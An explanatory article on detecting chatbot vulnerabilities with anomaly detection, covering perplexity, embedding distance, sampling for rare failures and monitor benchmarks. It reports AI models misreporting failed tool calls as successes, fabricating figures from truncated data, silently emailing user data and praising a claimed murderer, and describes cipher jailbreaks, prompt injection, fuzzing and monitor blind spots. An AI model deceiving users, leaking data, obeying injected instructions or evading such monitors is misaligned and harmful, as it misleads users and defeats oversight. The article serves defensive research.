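# Using anomaly detection to find vulnerabilities in AI chatbot responses

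## What an unusual response can and cannot reveal

Anomaly detection uses statistical methods to find items that depart from a normal pattern. Banks use it to detect stolen cards, and network engineers use it to detect intruders. Researchers now also apply it to AI chatbots built on large language models. An anomaly detector starts from examples of the chatbot's ordinary behaviour, scores each new response by how far it departs from them, and flags the responses with the highest scores. People then examine those responses for flaws that nobody had thought to test for. This works only to the extent that harmful responses are also unusual, and some are not.

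### What counts as a vulnerability

In ordinary software, "vulnerability" has a fairly settled meaning. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps a public database of software flaws, and every entry must meet the definition in NIST's *Vulnerabilities* (2022): a weakness in the logic of software or hardware that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability when exploited. Fixing one typically means changing the code. NIST also lists wider definitions, including a weakness that someone could exploit to violate a system's security policy. This definition suits chatbots better, because a chatbot can break its developer's rules even when all its code runs as written.

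There is no agreed definition of a vulnerability in a chatbot. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), whose paper *garak* describes a tool for finding weaknesses in language models, called the idea of an AI vulnerability "nebulous" and pointed out that a failure in one setting may not be a failure in another. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) gives a stricter definition, under which a vulnerability exists when an attacker who controls part of a model's input text can manipulate its output or alter what it does next. This definition excludes all failures that involve no attacker.

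Companies that pay for reports of flaws have to decide which ones qualify. OpenAI (2026) offers rewards for reports of safety problems even if they would not count as conventional security vulnerabilities, but it excludes tricks that merely make the model rude or extract facts that anyone could find with a search engine. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' policies, found seven vendors that reject reports where the supposed attack is expected model behaviour. A definition that fits this practice is that a confirmed vulnerability is a flaw that a tester can reproduce and that does harm or breaks the chatbot's rules.

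The best-known kind of vulnerability is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a chatbot to give an answer its developer trained it to refuse. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, assembled a large set of harmful and harmless conversations for testing detectors. ("Out-of-distribution" means unlike the data used to build a model or detector.) One of their jailbreaks is a question about how to sabotage an airliner's navigation system, written in a simple letter-substitution cipher.

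Leaks are another kind. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026, *Extracting books from production language models*) obtained long, nearly verbatim passages of copyrighted books from four commercial models tested in 2025, two of which needed no jailbreak. A chatbot can also leak its users' data. In one conversation that Feng and colleagues built, a user asks whether 17 is prime. The chatbot first sends an email with the user's conversation log and profile data attached, then answers correctly without mentioning the email.

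A chatbot may also obey instructions that someone has hidden in a document or web page. The user asks for a summary, and the planted text leads the chatbot to pass on a phishing link or to operate a tool that nobody asked it to use. (A tool here is an outside program, such as a database or a mail client, that the chatbot can call; a chatbot that works through tools is often called an agent.)

Lastly, a chatbot can deceive its user about an action that failed. In another conversation from Feng and colleagues, a user asks for a gym playlist, the tool returns an error, and the chatbot says the playlist is ready. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is in *Failure-Transparent Agents*. They gave six models 100 requests, each with a record of a failed tool call, and had people grade the responses. Without special instructions about failures, the models made unsupported claims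 of success in 22.8% of responses. The rate was 25% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 34% for Claude Sonnet 5. These errors were much more common when the prompt put pressure on the model. Among the first three models in the study, the rate reached 85% when the prompt forced a choice and was close to zero when the prompt was neutral.

### Testing without a correct answer

A programmer testing ordinary code can usually write down the right output in advance and compare, but this is seldom possible with chatbots. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, describe correctness in such systems as "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that the same question can produce many acceptable answers, and what is acceptable may depend on who is asking. The same test can also pass once and fail the next time although nobody has changed anything. *Challenges in Testing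 Large Language Model Based Software* (2025) notes that repeated queries can give inconsistent outputs even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make a model's choice of words deterministic. OpenAI's reward rules explicitly allow for this inconsistency, so a report that hidden text can hijack a user's agent qualifies if the hijacking works at least half the time.

Anomaly detection partly makes up for the missing answer key. A tester who does not know the right response can still check whether a response resembles those the chatbot normally gives. However, this method also flags legitimate responses that are unusual.

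### "Have I seen this before?"

In the most often quoted definition, from a 2009 review by Chandola and colleagues, anomalies are patterns that "do not conform to a well defined notion of normal behaviour". *Anomaly detection in online social networks* (2016) quotes this definition and adds that one must choose which features to observe before separating normal from abnormal. This matters for chatbots because a response may be ordinary in its wording but very odd in its length, or ordinary in both and odd only because of the error message that came just before it.

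Most chatbot monitoring relies not on anomaly detection but on a safety classifier, or guard model, trained on labelled safe and unsafe examples to recognise known kinds of harm. Feng and colleagues describe a safety classifier as answering "is this safe?" and an anomaly detector as answering "is this something I've seen before?" *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) draws the same contrast in terms of data. A classifier needs labelled examples of harm, which go out of date as new attacks and harms appear. An anomaly detector needs only safe examples, which it uses to give anything atypical a high score, so it has no bias towards a particular category of harm.

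The playlist conversation illustrates why a classifier may fail here. In the training data that Feng and colleagues used, every tool call succeeded and every conversation with a tool call was labeled "safe". A classifier trained on this data can learn that conversations with tool calls are safe, and then miss the first failed call. An anomaly detector should in principle flag the error message, because nothing like it appeared in the training data.

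A team first collects responses and chooses a reference set that defines what counts as normal. The detector then gives each new response an anomaly score. The team chooses a threshold using a separate batch of harmless responses, called the calibration set, and any response that scores above the threshold raises an alarm. Someone has to check each alarm and either confirm a vulnerability or dismiss the alarm. The team also needs to test the detector on kinds of failure that its examples don't include, and to update it as attacks, users and the chatbot change.

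### Unusual is not the same as harmful

Whether a response is unusual and whether it is harmful are separate matters, which gives four combinations.

The method is meant to find responses that are both unusual and harmful. In one of Feng and colleagues' test conversations, a user claims to have murdered 13 people and asks whether the chatbot is proud. The chatbot replies with gushing praise for the user's boldness. Many words in that reply have high perplexity, which means that a language model trained on safe conversations assigned them low probability.

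Other responses are unusual but harmless, and they cause false alarms. Feng and colleagues translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili, and a guard model alone flagged none of them. When the researchers added an anomaly detector, the combination flagged 98.4% of them. The detector compares a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) with those for familiar safe conversations. Both monitors scored whole conversations and used the language model Gemma 2 9B.

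A harmless oddity can still be worth investigating. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's responses after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced the increase to its own training, not to an attack. It had rewarded metaphors about creatures while teaching the model a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". No single use of the word would have justified an alarm, and the pattern became visible only in counts across a great many responses.

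Anomaly detection misses harmful responses that look ordinary. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) deliberately broke the tools of four AI agents and compared the final answers with the truth. In one run, an agent read a file that had been cut short, added up the half of the rows it had received, and reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. The answer was worded just as a correct one would be. Depending on the agent, between 6% and 26% of runs with a broken tool ended in a confident wrong answer. The rate was highest, at 38%, when the tool returned plausible but incomplete data. When the system refused permission, agents mostly admitted that they had failed.

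*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) also concludes that agents report failures honestly when they are notified of them, and that most fabrication happens when nothing in the input indicates a failure. The high rates that Zhu and colleagues found for visible failures do not really contradict this, since they came mainly from prompts that pushed the model towards a false answer. Unreported failures are the worse problem for anomaly detection because neither the input nor the response is obviously odd, and the answer conflicts only with facts outside the conversation. Kaynar and colleagues reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs with a different kind of check, in which a second model supervised the agent's steps and code compared the agent's final figures with what the tools had returned.

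Insecure computer code is hard to detect for a related reason. It looks much like safe code. In one conversation from Feng and colleagues, the user asks for a function that deletes a repair record from a database. The chatbot's function works, but it also lets an attacker insert database commands through the record's number. None of the nine monitors that the researchers built on Gemma 2 9B caught more than 1.8% of the insecure code conversations, even though their training data contained almost no insecure code. None caught more than 2.7% of the conversations with false reports like the playlist one, even though the playlist conversation included the error message. A response can differ from a detector's training examples without getting a high anomaly score.

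The remaining combination, responses that are both ordinary and harmless, makes up nearly all of a working chatbot's output. For example, a user asks whether 21 is prime, and the chatbot says that it is not. But a detector that scores only the final answer can't distinguish this case from one in which the chatbot first sent an email without mentioning it, as in the conversation about the number 17.

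### Four measures of a detector

Suppose that a detector scores 1,000 responses and that people later establish which of them were truly bad. The figures below are invented.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly bad | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Harmless | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of bad responses that trigger an alarm, here 30 out of 50, or 60%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless responses that trigger one, here 38 out of 950, or 4%. Precision is the share of alarms triggered by bad responses, here 30 out of 68, or about 44%. Precision affects the people checking alarms most directly, and it falls as bad responses become rarer, even if the detector gets no worse.

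A false-positive rate also depends on which harmless items are used to measure it. Feng and colleagues set their thresholds so that only 1% of familiar harmless conversations raised an alarm, and the same threshold produced the 98.4% false-positive rate for Swahili. A team can therefore learn little from a low published rate about users unlike those in the test.

Unlike these three measures, AUROC does not change when the threshold moves, because it depends only on the order of the scores. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. One of Chen and colleagues' detectors, which scores inputs by the activations they cause in LLaMA3-8B, reached 0.937. A simple classifier trained on labelled unsafe examples reached 0.972 on the same model. It therefore makes sense to use labelled examples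 of a harm where they exist, and the case for anomaly detection rests on harms that have no labelled examples.

### Finding flaws and blocking responses

A team can use the same scores to search for flaws, often before release, or to guard a chatbot while people are using it. The garak tool of Derczynski and colleagues searches for flaws. It sends a model up to thousands of hostile prompts in a run, scores the responses and logs those that seem to show a failure. Some of its scoring looks for fixed keywords, which its developers acknowledge detect a single known issue and do not generalise to unseen ones. An anomaly detector could flag failures that those keywords miss. Feng and colleagues mainly intend their design for guarding a chatbot in use, where an alarm can either block a response or send the conversation to the developer for review.

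A false alarm during a search for vulnerabilities wastes some of a reviewer's time, but in live blocking it denies a user an answer. With a detector like the one above, this could happen to almost any Swahili speaker. A blocking system must also decide within moments, usually from one conversation, whereas a search can run all night. Someone conducting a search can send the same prompt twenty times to learn whether a bad response recurs, or count words across a million responses to find that a chatbot overuses a word such as "goblin".

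Many published detectors score only the prompt, since blocking can begin before the chatbot responds. This is sensible for blocking attacks, because a strange prompt may well be one. But a strange prompt is much weaker evidence of a vulnerability. If a user sends a request in cipher and the chatbot declines it, the prompt was unusual but the chatbot did what its developer wanted.

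## Collecting responses and deciding what counts as normal

Both the responses a detector scores and its reference set can come from logs of real conversations or from automated testing, in which a program sends prompts to the chatbot and records its responses. The two sources tend to contain different flaws, and a response that is unusual in one may be common in the other.

### Logs and tests

Logs record what users ask, in the languages and proportions in which they ask it. They may also contain failures that no tester would think to provoke. However, they are unlabelled and private, and serious failures may be very rare in them. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) built a collection of dated prompts for testing jailbreak detectors. They point out that traffic from chatbot companies would give the most accurate test, but privacy restrictions made it unavailable, so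 they used WildChat, a collection of prompts that people sent to a publicly accessible chatbot. A company testing its own chatbot already has the logs, although its users' privacy still limits who may read them.

With automated testing, a team can examine a chatbot before release, choose the topics and repeat any prompt. The results don't show how often a failure will occur in real use, because the tester picked prompts that seemed likely to cause one. Test responses also differ from everyday ones, so if the reference set comes only from everyday conversations, a detector may give high anomaly scores to almost everything in a test run, including polite refusals of requests that ordinary users never make. A team that plans to search test responses should therefore include some harmless test responses in the reference set.

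### How testing tools provoke and judge responses

The garak tool of Derczynski and colleagues works much like a network scanner, which sends messages to a computer and analyses what comes back. In the 2024 version, each "probe" held prompts meant to bring out one kind of weakness. One probe tested whether the chatbot recommended software packages that don't exist, since an attacker could publish malware under the invented name. The tool could also alter prompts before sending them, for example by paraphrasing, encoding, or translating them into another language and back. Many probes used a fixed list of prompts, which limited what they could find. Garak therefore also had a probe in which a second language model, trained on conversations that had ended in failure, tried to steer its conversation with the chatbot towards the same kind of failure.

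Each probe comes with checks, called detectors, that score the chatbot's responses. They look for particular failures and are not anomaly detectors. Some search for phrases such as "successfully jailbroken". The check for invented packages looks up each name in the public index of Python software, and others use classifiers trained to recognise toxic language or misleading claims.

The current version of garak is much larger. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* lists more than 190 probes in version 0.18.0. The probes can test a bare model or a complete application with its tools and safeguards. By default, garak collects five responses to each prompt. It logs apparent failures and also records every attempt in a full report. The full report is more useful for anomaly detection than the failure log because it includes the responses that passed garak's own checks.

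*Exposing the Blind Spots* (2025) describes a prototype fuzzer built by the security company CrowdStrike. Fuzzing is an old method of testing software by feeding it large numbers of altered inputs to see what breaks. Here the inputs are prompts, which come from testers, databases of known attacks, and language models modified so that they no longer refuse requests. The fuzzer picks a way to alter a prompt, sends the result to the chatbot and scores the response. It then favours the alterations that have worked best so far. The scores come from a set of fixed rules, a language model, and a classifier trained on examples of prompt injection (hidden or hostile instructions in a model's input).

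In CrowdStrike's internal tests, the refusal score started at 0.971. It fell to 0.875 with one set of alterations and to 0.681 when the fuzzer respelled prompts in "leetspeak", which replaces letters with similar-looking digits. The company warns that results may vary with the model. A lower refusal score doesn't prove that the responses were harmful, since a chatbot that misreads a garbled request may fail to refuse it.

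A search guided by past success tends to repeat the same trick. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this by requiring the prompts to differ from one another. Their program found 47 vulnerabilities in GPT-OSS-20B across all six categories they studied with this rule, and 39 across four categories without it. These are small counts from one model, but such repetition is a real problem for anomaly detection. If a test run produces hundreds of copies of one failure and they end up in the reference set, that failure will look normal.

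### Why one response per prompt is too few

If a chatbot fails on a certain prompt with probability p, independently each time, the chance that it gives k good responses in a row is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one failure in k responses is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each response has a 5% chance (p) of showing the failure, a tester will see it at least once 14.3% of the time with three responses, 22.6% with five, and 92.3% with fifty. With garak's default of five, a tester would miss the failure more than three times out of four. The table gives the chance of seeing at least one failure for this and other values of p.

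| Failure probability | 1 response | 3 responses | 5 responses | 50 responses | 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 87.5% | 96.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 5% | 14.3% | 22.6% | 92.3% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 4.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 63.2% |

A few good responses therefore prove very little. At the usual 95% confidence level, three good responses in a row are compatible with a failure probability as high as 63%. For larger samples, if all k responses are good, the upper limit on the failure probability is roughly 3/k, so it takes about 3,000 good responses in a row to rule out a failure probability above 0.1%.

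How often repeated responses differ depends partly on temperature, because a higher setting makes word choice more random. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures, and a language model judged whether it had refused, partly complied or complied. The verdict varied across the 20 responses for 18% to 28% of prompts, depending on the model. Between 5% and 12% of prompts got mixed verdicts even at temperature 0, although some of this was inconsistency in the judge, and about 13% to 24% did at temperature 1. Testers should therefore use the same temperature as the product.

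Larsen recommends collecting one response per prompt at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, and ten when combining several temperatures. For Llama 3.1 8B, the verdict from these small samples matched the overall verdict from many responses more than 97% of the time. Samples of this size work well for learning what a model usually does with a prompt, but they can miss a vulnerability that appears only once in a thousand responses.

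In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, Luo and Gowda (2026) also arrived at about three responses per prompt, which revealed most of the successful jailbreaks they observed. They collected one to five responses per prompt from distilgpt2, two small Qwen2.5 models and Gemma, and counted a prompt as a successful jailbreak if any of its responses looked harmful. They also tried using inconsistency between the responses to detect jailbreaks. They used simple rules to decide which responses were harmful, and they had few successes to count. With three responses per prompt, they found 16 for distilgpt2 and only 4 for Gemma.

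This finding is consistent with the formula, because "most of what the researchers observed" means most of what five responses revealed. Suppose that 10 of 100 prompts cause a failure half the time and the other 90 cause one 0.1% of the time. On average, three responses to each prompt would expose 9 of the 100 prompts and five would expose 10, so three would seem nearly enough. With 10,000 responses to each, all 100 prompts would almost certainly produce a failure. The count levels off after three responses because most of the prompts that fail often have already failed, and the rare failures have hardly begun to appear.

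Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) ran almost exactly this experiment in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They sent 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak added, to five models and collected 10,000 responses to each request from each model. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but at least one of its 10,000 responses was harmful for 74.0% of them. The share rose from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4 and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B.

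An automatic judge decided which responses were harmful, and its mistakes add up over so many responses. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, those mistakes alone would make 63% of requests appear to produce a harmful response. But with the same judge, the figure for Olmo-3-7B was only 17.9%, so unless the judge was much less accurate on Llama's responses, its mistakes explain only a small part of Llama's 74%.

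### Finding rare failures with fewer responses

Few teams can collect 10,000 responses to every prompt. Angell and colleagues reduce the number needed with importance sampling. They alter the model's activations so that it produces harmful responses more often, then collect responses from the altered model. To correct for the alteration, they estimate the probability of harm as the average of h × P/Q over the responses. h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other, P is the probability that the original model would have produced that response, and Q is the probability that the altered model would. With 500 responses, this method can estimate probabilities of around 0.01%. It requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial chatbots.

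An earlier method needs only the probabilities that the model assigns to its tokens (words or pieces of words). In *Output Scouting*, Bell and Fonseca (2024) imagined an auditor who may collect only 1,000 responses to a question such as whether one can ignore a court summons. Their program generates each response at an adjusted temperature and records how probable its tokens would have been at the normal temperature. After a few responses, it fits a curve relating temperature to average token probability. It uses the curve to pick the temperature for each new response, so that the collection covers a chosen range from likely to unlikely responses.

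For the court summons question, people judged 6 of 1,000 ordinary responses from Llama-3-8B to be catastrophic, compared with 28 of 1,000 generated with Output Scouting. For Mistral-7B, the numbers were 0 and 50. The Output Scouting counts show that a catastrophic response is possible, but they don't measure how often users would see one, because the program deliberately generates responses that the model would rarely give.

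Bell and Fonseca also warn against confusing rare responses with catastrophic ones. A dangerous answer may begin with a few improbable words, such as "Yes, you can", and continue in predictable language. Some of the catastrophic responses they found had an average token probability close to 0.6. An anomaly detector that averages over a whole response could easily miss them.

Rewording a prompt can uncover more failures than repeating it. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite harmful requests in 25 ways without trying to make them more persuasive. Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of responding harmfully to one request about spreading xenophobia, but a 19% chance for one paraphrase of it. With a fixed budget, it makes sense to try many wordings a few times each, and to repeat a prompt many times only if its responses are inconsistent or a failure would be especially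 serious.

*BLOOM-WILT* (2026) combines the two approaches. An auditing model revises its conversational strategy after each scored round, and a second component steers the target model's responses towards the behaviour being tested. Across four models and eight behaviours, the method beat the standard version of the same auditor in 30 of 32 comparisons. The responses it relied on were no less probable than those from the standard version.

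### Choosing the reference set

The reference set should come from the same product as the responses the detector will score, with the same model version, standing instructions and tools. It should also cover the languages users write in and the kinds of task they bring. Otherwise the detector can flag harmless conversations, as Feng and colleagues' monitor did with nearly every one in Swahili.

Piet and colleagues took jailbreaks from JailbreakHub, a collection gathered from Reddit, Discord and other sites, and harmless prompts from WildChat. JailbreakHub also contains harmless prompts, but the researchers excluded them because they come from forums devoted mostly to role-play and invented worlds, which is not how most people use a chatbot. Using separate sources carries a risk, since a detector can appear to recognise jailbreaks when it has only learned to tell the two sources apart by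 their style.

The labels in such collections also need checking. Piet and colleagues started with 3,219 prompts that JailbreakHub listed as jailbreaks and had 2,674 after removing duplicates. Only about 900 of these were the kind of jailbreak they were studying, which works with any harmful request. Many of the others were long role-play stories written to get explicit content.

Duplicate responses cause two problems. If a company's own test script sends the same question every hour, thousands of copies of one response may fill the log, and the detector will treat that response as the most normal one. Copies can also end up in both the reference set and the calibration set. The calibration copies then get very low anomaly scores, so the team sets the threshold too low and gets more false alarms than it expected.

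Exact matching misses copies that differ by a word or a space. To remove such copies from a set of prompts, Larsen converted the text to lower case, collapsed the spaces, and kept only the first of any group that was at least 90% similar. This would work equally well for responses. Recording the number of copies is useful because a sudden increase in one response may be a sign of trouble.

### Harmful examples in the reference set

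Real logs contain attacks and failures, and the detector will treat any that remain in the reference set as normal. If a detector scores each response by its distance from the nearest reference example, a single jailbroken response in the reference set is enough to make it miss every later one that closely resembles it. A detector that compares responses with an average is less sensitive to a few bad examples, but many of them will shift the average.

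Reading everything is seldom possible, so Piet and colleagues used a filter to decide what to read. They generated a response to each WildChat prompt with a Mistral model and ran OpenAI's moderation tool, a safety classifier, on the responses. It flagged about 1,200 as toxic. The researchers read the prompts that produced those responses and found 54 jailbreaks, which they relabelled, leaving 19,650 prompts that they counted as harmless. The 54 jailbreaks made up about 0.3% of the collection, so if the filter caught most of them, reading 1,200 prompts at random would have turned up only about three.

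The filter could not catch a jailbreak that failed against Mistral, or one that produced a harmful response in mild language. It was also designed to clean a set of prompts. The other 1,150 or so prompts had led to responses that the tool flagged as toxic, but apparently stayed in the harmless set because they were not jailbreaks. That is reasonable for a detector that scores prompts, but a team building one that scores responses would also have to remove the responses that really were toxic, whatever had caused them.

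A safety classifier also leaves unfamiliar kinds of harm in the reference set. A team can partly make up for this by scoring each item in the set against the rest and reading those with the highest scores. This can expose an isolated failure, but a failure that the chatbot repeats often will have many close neighbours and get a low score. Reviewers should delete only the harmful items, because deleting everything that looks odd would also remove the few examples of rare languages and unusual tasks, and the detector would then raise false alarms on harmless responses of those kinds.

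## Scoring responses from their text

A tester who has only the text of a chatbot's responses can score them in three main ways. The tester can use a language model to measure how surprising the wording is, compare a response's meaning with that of familiar responses, or repeat a prompt and check whether the answers agree. These methods differ in the resources they need and the flaws they miss.

### Perplexity

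To compute perplexity, the tester runs the response through a language model, which can be much smaller than the chatbot. The model works through the text one token at a time and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The detector keeps the probability p of the token that actually did come next. For a response of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n)

If every token in a text has a probability of 0.35, the text's perplexity is 1/0.35, or about 2.9. This is roughly the perplexity of choosing among three equally likely tokens at every step.

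The tester has to decide whether to give the language model the user's prompt along with the response. An answer in Swahili may have a high perplexity on its own but a much lower one after a question in Swahili, so including the prompt prevents some false alarms. Including it can also hide failures, because a harmful answer is easier to predict after a prompt that demands one. Each score takes only one pass through a small model, so a tester can usually compute scores with and without the prompt.

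Averaging over a whole response can hide a few very odd tokens, which might be part of a leaked password. Suppose that 95 of a response's 100 tokens have a probability of 0.5 and the other five have a probability of 0.001. The response's perplexity is only 2.7, lower than the 2.9 of a text whose tokens all have a probability of 0.35.

A sliding window reduces this dilution. The detector computes the perplexity of tokens 1 to 10, then of tokens 2 to 11, and so on, and keeps the highest value. If the five odd tokens are next to each other, one window holds all five and has a perplexity of about 45, while windows with no odd tokens score 2.9. Windows help much less if the odd tokens are scattered. If 20 tokens separate each odd token from the next, no window holds more than one, and the highest value is 3.7.

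Windows also cause more false alarms. A 100-token response has 91 ten-token windows, and an uncommon surname or an order number in any of them can produce a high score. Longer responses have more windows and therefore more chances of a false alarm, so it makes sense to compare each response with harmless ones of similar length.

Averages can hide patterns in other measures too. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) examines entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Average entropy was similar for safe and jailbreak prompts, but in jailbreak prompts entropy tended to move steadily in one direction from token to token. The method uses the model's intermediate layers, so a tester who has only text can't use it.

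A more serious weakness of perplexity is that harmful text can be fluent. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested perplexity on jailbreak prompts aimed at six older models from the Llama 2, Vicuna and Guanaco families. The AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.82 for prompts from AutoDAN, a program that evolves jailbreaks by mutating and recombining them. For one group of jailbreaks written by people, it was between 0.49 and 0.53, about as good as guessing. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested a filter with a ten-token window on fluent jailbreak prompts, and the filter did not raise an alarm in any of 3,000 tests.

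Both studies scored prompts. There is little reason to expect perplexity to work better on responses, since a chatbot usually writes harmful answers as fluently as harmless ones. Perplexity is more useful for finding responses that are odd in form, such as those with garbled text, a sudden change of language or a stray access key.

### Text that is too predictable

Unusually low perplexity can also indicate a jailbreak. Chen, Xia and colleagues tested jailbreaks that exploit formats missing from a model's safety training, such as ciphers. On one set aimed at Llama 2 7B, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.007, meaning the jailbreak prompts were almost always more predictable than the harmless ones. Reversing the score would have raised the AUROC to 0.993. A detector should therefore flag perplexity far above or below the usual range.

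The best-known use of low perplexity is to search for leaked training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) generated many texts with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and looked for those to which it gave an unusually high likelihood. For example, a model that gives a high probability to each correct digit of a stranger's phone number has probably memorised the number, because the digits are otherwise hard to predict.

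Ranking texts by likelihood alone produced many false positives, such as a single phrase repeated many times. The researchers therefore compared GPT-2's likelihood with a second estimate of how predictable the text was, which came from another language model in some rankings and from the compression program zlib in one. A repeated phrase compresses to almost nothing, so its low perplexity is expected, but if a string of random letters and digits, which hardly compresses, has low perplexity, the model has probably memorised it. Dividing the compressed size by the logarithm of the perplexity puts such strings near the top of the list. Another ranking used the lowest perplexity in any window of 50 tokens, because a memorised passage may be surrounded by ordinary text.

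Carlini and colleagues combined three ways of generating text with six ways of ranking it and took 100 candidates from each combination. They checked all 1,800 by hand, and OpenAI helped confirm the matches. More than 600, about a third, were exact copies of training data, and the share reached 67% in the best combination. Some of the copies included people's names, phone numbers and email addresses.

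The hand-checked examples were a small part of what GPT-2 had memorised. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reports 165,628 distinct memorised sequences of 50 tokens in GPT-2's output, although one long passage can contain several. Only 0.135% of the generated tokens were memorised text, which gives some idea of how much the earlier rankings helped.

More recently, Ahmed and colleagues extracted books from commercial chatbots without relying on an anomaly score. They knew which books they were looking for and could compare the responses with the originals. Scores like those of Carlini and colleagues are useful when a tester doesn't know what a model may have memorised.

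### Distance between embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. A model called an encoder produces it, and texts that express the same idea in different words should get similar embeddings. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

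In the simplest detector, the tester embeds the reference set once. The detector then embeds each new response, finds the k-th most similar reference response, and uses 1 minus their cosine similarity as the anomaly score. Setting k to 5 rather than 1 protects against a stray harmful response in the reference set. Scoring a response requires one pass through the encoder and one comparison with every reference response, which takes little compute even with tens of thousands of references.

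The harmful responses this method misses are typically on familiar topics. For example, "I can't tell you how to pick this lock" and "Here is how to pick this lock" are opposite responses, but their embeddings may be close because the responses share a topic and most of their words. A leaked password in a long answer is also easy to miss because it barely changes the embedding of the whole answer. A tester can reduce this second problem by embedding each paragraph separately.

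*Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) used a nearest-neighbour detector of this kind as a baseline. On six collections of toxic text, its AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.84. On harmful prompts from the BeaverTails collection, it was 0.22. An AUROC so far below 0.5 means the harmful prompts were generally closer to the reference set than new harmless texts were.

### Trust The Typical

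Ganguly and colleagues' own detector, Trust The Typical, replaces the single distance with twelve features, four computed from each of three encoders' embeddings of the text.

Two of the features use a ball around each reference text, just large enough to reach that text's k-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. The other two use a ball around the new text, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour in its test batch. In the table, m is the number of reference texts.

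| Name in the paper | How the detector computes it | Depends on the test batch? |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 if the new text is inside any reference text's ball, otherwise 0 | No |
| Density | Number of reference texts' balls that contain the new text, divided by k × m | No |
| Recall | Number of reference texts inside the new text's ball, divided by m | Yes |
| Coverage | 1 if any reference text is inside the new text's ball, otherwise 0 | Yes |

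The features called precision and recall have nothing to do with the precision and recall of a detector's alarms.

Finally, a density model estimates how common each combination of the twelve numbers is among safe texts. In the main tests, the researchers fitted it to about 40,000 safe texts, mostly from public collections of instructions and conversations. One version is a Gaussian mixture, which describes the safe data as a sum of bell-shaped clusters and gives improbable combinations a high anomaly score. The other is a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of the safe data.

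Two of the features depend on the batch, so the same response can get a different score when the other responses in the batch change. Batch size also matters. For harmless texts, the paper proves that the feature called recall has an average value of k/n, where n is the number of texts in the batch. If k is 5, this average is 0.5% in a batch of 1,000 and 16% in a batch of 32, so a density model fitted to one batch size may not suit another.

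A bigger problem is that the two batch features may not help find rare failures. In a test batch with hundreds of similar attacks, each attack has close neighbours, so its ball is small and contains few or no reference texts. This makes the attack look abnormal. A single attack among ordinary texts has no such neighbours, so its ball must be large enough to include k ordinary texts. It then contains, on average, the same share of the reference set, k/n, as the ball around a harmless text.

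Most of the detector's accuracy comes from these two features. Ganguly and colleagues tested versions with and without them on four sets of harmful text. The error rate was 0.1% to 1.6% with all four features, and 21% to 35% with only the two that don't depend on the batch. The higher range is probably a better guide to how the detector would perform on a live chatbot, where attacks are rare. A team could stabilize the scores by scoring every response alongside the same fixed batch of ordinary responses, but the published results would not apply to that setup.

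The paper defines this error rate as the share of safe texts that raise an alarm when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones. Its figures instead fit the share of harmful texts that the detector misses when 5% of safe texts raise an alarm. One test, with 250 safe texts and 46 harmful ones, gave a rate of 4.35%, which matches 2 of the 46 harmful texts but no whole number of the 250 safe ones. The results below are therefore given as miss rates at a false-positive rate of 5%.

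Ganguly and colleagues compared Trust The Typical with guard models such as Llama Guard, DuoGuard and PolyGuard, two commercial moderation services, and older out-of-distribution methods. On six collections of toxic comments and hate speech, its support vector version had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.99 and missed between 2.0% and 18.6% of harmful texts. The strongest competitor was the moderation service Perspective API, which did slightly better on the Civil Comments collection but missed 52% of harmful texts in OffensEval, where Trust The Typical missed 2%. The safe and harmful texts came from different collections, so the detectors may partly have been recognising which collection a text came from.

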